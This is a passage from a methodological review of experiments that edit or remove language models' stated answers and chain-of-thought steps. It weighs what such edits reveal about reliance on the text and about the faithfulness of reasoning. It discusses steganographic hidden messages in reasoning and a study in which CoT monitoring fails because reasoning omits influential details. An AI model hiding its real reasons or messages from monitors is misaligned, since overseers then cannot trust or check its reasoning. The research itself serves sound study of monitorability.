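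Ratings moved further towards the donor's confidence than they did in the controls. The effect was strongest at layer 26 of 62, and it did not occur when the activations were copied one token later. At the last token before the rating, the effect appeared in later layers. This order suggests that the model assesses the answer at the line break and retrieves the assessment when it has to give a rating.

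Another test indicates how much the line break contributes. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer tokens with averages, which reduced high confidence ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break in one layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none.

They also blocked attention between selected tokens, using a short prompt. When the last token could not attend to the line break, about 21% of the ratings changed. When it could not attend to the question and answer, about 10% changed, no more than in a control. The researchers say this rules out the idea that the model computes its confidence only when asked, but it shows only that the model doesn't do so at the last token alone. In the longer prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the answer from the rating, and the model could also assess the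 answer at some of those. The researchers call the stored assessment the dominant route, not the only one.

Unlike the answers that Cox and colleagues could predict, this assessment seems to form only once the answer appears. Editing the activations just before the model wrote its answer did not change its confidence rating. In an answer ablation, removing an answer would therefore also remove the model's assessment of it, and the model would assess a swapped-in answer as soon as it had read it, before the next question.

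The prompt may have encouraged the assessment, because it begins by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading an answer produces exactly the same activations as writing it. This holds only if all the earlier tokens are the same, and here they differed because the prompt for the original answers started with the instructions about confidence. The model's ratings under the two prompts correlated at 0.63.

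In Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, overwriting the line break with average activations did not disrupt the ratings. The written reasoning also contained information about confidence, especially at the end, so the model probably had another source for its ratings.

### What a text edit leaves unchanged

Since later text can't affect them, the activations for the token at position i after layer l are

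hᵢ(l) = F_l(x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xᵢ are the tokens up to position i, and F_l is the model's computation up to layer l. If an experimenter changes only token k, the activations before position k stay the same. The model recomputes the activations at k and all later positions, including those where the token is unchanged.

How much stays the same therefore depends on where the edit is:

| Edit | Activations that stay the same | Activations that the model recomputes |
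|---|---|---|
| "xx" replaces the letter of a first answer | Everything up to the letter | The placeholder, the next message and the second answer |
| A wrong number replaces the result at the end of a correct solution | The problem and all the steps | The number and everything after it |
| "Acknowledged" replaces the second of five replies | The first two user messages and the first reply | Everything from the second reply onwards |
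| The system prompt gains a secret choice | Only the words before the addition | The whole game |

When researchers remove a stated answer A or replace it with B, the activations just before the answer still favour A. If the model then returns to A, it may have worked the answer out again or used information already in those activations. Editing the text can't distinguish between these explanations.

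Asking the question in a fresh chat does not separate them either. If the system prompt and question are the same, the model computes the same activations over that text as in the original conversation. A researcher would have to change those activations directly, as Lindsey did to make Claude accept an inserted word as its own.

However, the earlier activations can't contain the outcome of a random draw. If a model gives A and B equal probability and the software picks A, the letter is the only record of that pick in the text the model reads next. Once an experimenter hides it, A and B are again equally likely, apart from any effect of the placeholder and the new message. If the model gave A a probability of 99%, hiding the letter removes very little information. This fits the latitude experiments, in which Gemma 3 12B changed hidden answers more often when it had been less confident.

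## What an effect, or the lack of one, allows one to conclude

The six main experiments differ in which parts of a conversation they edit and which questions follow, so effects of similar size can support quite different claims.

| Study | What changes | Replacement | Next question | Metric | Baseline | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | The letter of the first answer | "xx" | The same one, with advice | Change rate | The answer left visible | A visible answer makes the model less likely to change it |
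| Armstrong | The model's first turn | Yes or No | Another one about the same subject | Coupling | The opposite forced answer | An answer shifts the model's answers to related questions |
| Garcia | The closing line of a solution | Nothing, a neutral sentence or a wrong answer | The same problem | Accuracy and follow rate | The intact solution, and the question alone | Small models often take their answer from the closing line |
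| Li and colleagues | One or all earlier replies | "Acknowledged" | The user's recorded messages | Task score | The original conversation | Earlier replies help on some tasks and hurt on others |
| Wu | The user's report of the model's choice | A false report | A request to elaborate | Acceptance rate | A true report | Most models notice a false report while their answer is visible |
| Shkolnikov | A game that contains no choice | The same game with a choice written in | Which option the model chose | Probabilities of the options | The game without a choice | A model names the same option reliably once it is in the text |

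Wu leaves the stated answer in place and Shkolnikov adds a choice, so neither measures how far a model relies on an answer it gave. Of the other four studies, only Garcia's both removes and swaps answers on the same kind of problem. Li and colleagues only remove replies, and Armstrong only forces answers. Kumaran and colleagues hide answers about latitudes but swap answers only on the easy even-number task. This limits what one can conclude from each study, because removing an answer and swapping it test different things.

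### Combining a removal with a swap

Removing the stated answer tests whether the model needs it, while swapping it for a different one tests whether a stated answer can determine the later one. Together, the two tests can give four patterns of results. In this invented example, the model originally answered A, and the swap replaces A with B.

| Pattern (invented data) | Change rate, A shown | Change rate, answer removed | Chooses B, answer removed | Chooses B, B shown |
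|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient but redundant | 5% | 6% | 3% | 60% |
| Reliance well supported | 5% | 45% | 15% | 70% |
| Possible disruption | 5% | 45% | 15% | 16% |
| No reliance found | 5% | 6% | 3% | 4% |

In the redundant pattern, showing B raises the share of B from 3% to 60%, so a stated answer is enough to change the later one. Removing the answer changes almost nothing because the model can recompute A. The model may normally read the answer and recompute it only when the answer is missing, so a researcher who ran only the removal would wrongly conclude that the model ignores its stated answer. Garcia's smallest Qwen model fits this pattern, since it solved 96% of the problems without an answer line but followed a wrong line in 63% of cases.

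Reliance is well supported when a model's accuracy falls without its stated answer and the model follows a substituted one. Qwen 2.5-7B seems to meet both conditions in Garcia's tests, since its accuracy fell from 61% to 27% without the answer line and it never gave the right answer after a forcefully worded wrong one. But in a separate test where Garcia ignored minus signs in marking, the model scored 99% without the line, so by that marking it belongs in the redundant pattern.

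If removal changes the answer but the model doesn't follow the swap, the edit may have disrupted the model. In Garcia's results, Phi-3-mini got 34% of the problems right with the original answer line, 41% with one placeholder and 90% with another. Losing a correct answer can't by itself raise accuracy by 56 points, so the placeholder's wording must have affected how the model wrote its answer or how Garcia's software read it. Alternatively, a model that doesn't follow the swap may rely on its own answers but detect that the swapped-in one is foreign. A less conspicuous substitute would help to test this.

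If neither removing the answer line nor replacing it with a wrong one changes the model's final answer, the test finds no reliance on the stated answer for that task. Qwen 2.5-32B solved every problem without the answer line and followed a wrong line in only 1% of cases. This result may not hold for harder problems, and a small sample can miss a weak effect. Even if a model follows the wrong line in none of 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as 3%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of 100 trials would contain no cases.

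Averages can also make two effects seem to occur together when no single question shows both. Suppose removing the stated answer changes the model's final answer on 40 of 100 questions, and the model adopts a swapped-in answer on 40. If these are the same 40 questions, there is good evidence that the model relies on its stated answers to them. If the two sets don't overlap, no question shows both effects. Researchers therefore need to compare the results of the two edits question by question.

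The same applies to changes in opposite directions. When Garcia corrupted the last steps of 300 solutions that had no answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, because 45 answers became correct and 10 became wrong.

### Total and direct effects

When a solution contains both reasoning and an answer line, the reasoning can affect the later answer in two ways. The model can use the steps directly, or the steps can determine the answer line, which the model then uses. The total effect includes both routes. The direct effect leaves out the second one, because the experimenter keeps the answer line fixed:

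total effect = accuracy with correct steps and the line they lead to − accuracy with wrong steps and the line they lead to

direct effect = accuracy with correct steps and a fixed line − accuracy with wrong steps and the same line

Lanham and colleagues measured something close to a total effect, because their inserted mistakes could change the answer line. Garcia kept the answer line fixed and measured a direct effect. The same model can have a large total effect and a small direct effect.

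Garcia's experiment, which crossed right and wrong steps with right and wrong lines, is an example. For Qwen 2.5-3B, wrong steps lowered accuracy from 100% to 95% when the line was correct, a direct effect of 5 points. With wrong steps and a wrong line, accuracy was 2%. If wrong steps always led to a wrong line, their total effect would be 98 points. If they did so half the time, accuracy would average (95% + 2%) / 2 = 48.5%, and the total effect would be 51.5 points. The experiment doesn't measure how often wrong steps lead to a wrong line, because Garcia fixed the lines in advance.

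The 98 points can't be divided between the steps and the line in a single correct way, because the steps matter more when the line is wrong. The steps account for 5 points if they are changed first and 38 if the line is changed first, so anyone reporting the line's share needs to state what the steps were when the line was changed.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a similar idea to test single reasoning steps. It adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step and in the surrounding text. Changing the surrounding text is useful because a step may have little effect when other sentences contain the same information, but a larger effect when they don't.

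An effect of the answer line also doesn't show that the reasoning steps had no influence on that line when the model first wrote it. An inserted line doesn't depend on the steps, so the test measures only how the model uses a finished line. To find out how the model produced the original line, the experimenter has to edit the steps before the model writes it, or interrupt the model partway, as Garcia did.

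### Whether dependence amounts to faithfulness

Researchers often use such effects to judge whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is faithful. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that these tests check something easier, namely whether the final answer depends on the CoT alone. That dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the CoT to reflect how the model reached its answer.

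It is not necessary because the text could be an accurate record of a process that also produces the answer directly:

written reasoning ← internal process → answer

Editing the record could leave the answer unchanged even if the record was accurate. A change in the answer wouldn't prove the record accurate either, because the answer could depend on the text in a way that readers can't see. The essay's example is steganography, in which the text appears to give one reason but carries a hidden message with another.

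Most answer ablations test a weaker condition, that the answer depends at least partly on the text. The argument applies even more clearly to this condition, because an answer that partly depends on the text can also depend on factors not mentioned in it.

In the first half of the argument, nostalgebraist expects models to need their reasoning least on easy questions. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found this pattern in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one reasoning step, removed everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The models ignored the corrupted reasoning on easy tasks but followed it on hard ones. Jia and Mu also distinguish "load-bearing" reasoning, which constrains what comes next, from faithful reasoning.

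An explanation that the model didn't use may or may not be accurate, and researchers usually don't know enough about the internal process to confirm that it is. "Paris is in France, where most people speak French" could correctly list the facts behind an answer even if the model never used the written sentence. A calculation such as "604 + 40 = 644" is a stronger claim because it implies that the model got 644 from 604. If changing 604 doesn't affect the result, the model probably didn't calculate it that way, at least in the edited run.

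The second half has better experimental support, and from ordinary omissions rather than hidden messages. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records, with ten diagnoses to choose from. They looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning, so it needed the reasoning. They then deleted one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled new chains of thought. The share of correct answers that the detail influenced must be at least

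(accuracy with the detail − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the detail

If accuracy fell from 50% to 40%, for example, the detail influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. This assumes that adding the detail doesn't increase the number of answers the model gets right without using it. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either detail as a reason.

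Bürger and colleagues also measured direct effects. They took reasoning that the model had written without the detail, found where the model settled on its answer, and added the detail to the record while keeping the reasoning fixed. This had only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the detail's influence therefore went through the reasoning, which the model needed to reach its answer but which didn't mention that influence.

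Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that omits an influence on the answer may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't describe everything a network computes. Many chains of thought that failed one common test of faithfulness because they left out an influential hint passed other tests, more than half of them in some models. This disagreement doesn't show which test is right. But whether an omission makes the text unfaithful or only incomplete, an effect of the text on the answer is no evidence that the text gives all the reasons.

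### Text the model would not have written

The same essay objects that these experiments attribute text to the model that it didn't write. It imagines an experimenter asking someone for the most common language in Paris. A machine takes over the person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets them choose the last word. They must either contradict what they just said by answering "French" or give a false answer, "Italian". A model that gives the true answer in this position counts as unfaithful, although it has only corrected a mistake it wouldn't have made. Its response to such strange text may reveal little about how it uses text it wrote itself.

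One option is to substitute answers that the model sometimes gives. If a model answers the same question 100 times and gives A in 70 runs and B in 30, B is a reasonable substitute for A because the model often gives B.

When the answer is one token long, a conversation with an inserted B is identical to one in which the software happened to draw B, because all the text before the answer is the same in every run. The experimenter can therefore measure the effect of the stated answer without editing anything, by comparing the later answers in runs that drew A with those in runs that drew B. The software's random draw assigns runs to the two groups, as in a randomised trial.

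This simple comparison fails if the model reasons before it answers, because runs that end in B usually also contain different reasoning. The experimenter must then hold the reasoning fixed and resample only the answer. After complete reasoning, though, the model may give B so little probability that it hardly ever appears.

The resampled text also has to come from the same question. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a navigation model's reasoning with text from the model's own outputs. It used the same text for every image, and that text concluded that the model should turn right, even when the path went straight or left. The wording was typical of the model, but the model would probably not have written it about many of those images.

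Resampling is also impractical for questions on which the model is nearly certain. If it gives B in 1% of runs, the experimenter needs about 100 runs to get one B. In Armstrong's study, the instruction-tuned models were less than 90% confident in the second answer for 7,010 of 34,200 test pairs (about 20%). Each question appears equally often as the first and the second, so a similar share of the first answers should be uncertain enough to resample. The results would apply only to such questions, but uncertain answers are the easiest for an earlier answer to change.

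### Backup mechanisms

Even a plausible edit can change how a model works out its answer. In studies of attention heads, researchers have disabled the heads that normally perform a task and found that others take over. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, looked for a similar switch in written reasoning. (Their first author is not the Kang who studied the order of questions.)

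Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. For 204 + 443, the model first adds 400 to get 604, then 40 to get 644, then 3 to get 647. They changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next number reflected the change. If the second step read 704 + 40 instead of 604 + 40, a model that used the written number would continue with 744. Across 256 problems, the model followed the change in the second step only 21.1% of the time.

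The researchers then fixed how much each token attends to the earlier ones. When they used attention patterns from unedited runs on other problems, the model followed the change 73.3% of the time. With patterns from edited runs, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention was not enough to cause the increase. The model seems to normally use the written number but to draw on other parts of the text when the number looks wrong.

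Kang and colleagues also tested the last stage, at which the model only has to copy the finished sum. Altering that sum is close to swapping a stated answer. The model copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. They conclude that when it gave the original sum, it had already determined its answer independently of the written reasoning. However, their own attention experiment suggests another explanation, that the edit itself made the model stop using the written sum.

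The evidence comes mainly from one model on easy arithmetic, and most other steps showed a weaker attention effect. Fixing the attention also prevents the model from reacting to an error in its usual way, so the two follow rates may measure different things. The 73.3% suggests how much the model uses a number when nothing seems wrong, and the 21.1% measures how often it follows a number that is visibly wrong. Both are useful because models also make mistakes in normal use.

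Backup mechanisms mainly weaken conclusions from the lack of an effect. A model may use its stated answer in ordinary runs but recompute the answer when an experimenter removes or alters it. But if the model follows a swapped answer, the stated answer must have influenced it. Activation edits can also produce an effect when the model doesn't normally use the edited representation. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such an edit activated an unused pathway and changed the output.

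Resampled answers also reduce this problem. If the software draws B and the model then corrects it, the same correction would occur in normal use, so it is part of the behaviour under study and not caused by the edit.

### A protocol for a sound experiment

1. Choose questions on which the model is sometimes unsure. Ask each one many times with no earlier answer in the text, and record how often the model gives each answer.
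2. Take the original answer A and a substitute B from those runs. If reasoning comes first, keep it fixed and resample only the answer.
3. Prepare copies of the conversation that show A, show B or show no answer, with the same next message in each. Use at least two placeholders for the missing answer, and match their length to the text they replace.
4. Run every copy several times, including the unedited one.
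5. If the text contains reasoning, combine right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answers to measure direct effects. In separate runs, let the model rewrite everything after an edited step to measure total effects.
6. Compare the change rate after removal with the rate in the unedited runs, and the follow rate with how often the model gives B when no answer is shown. Report the results for each question and count changes in both directions.
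7. In further copies, ask the model whether it wrote the answer. Include unedited conversations to measure false alarms.
8. Settle the wording and the marking rules on one set of questions, then test on another. Read some of the answers by hand, because a misplaced minus sign can make a correct answer look like a changed one.
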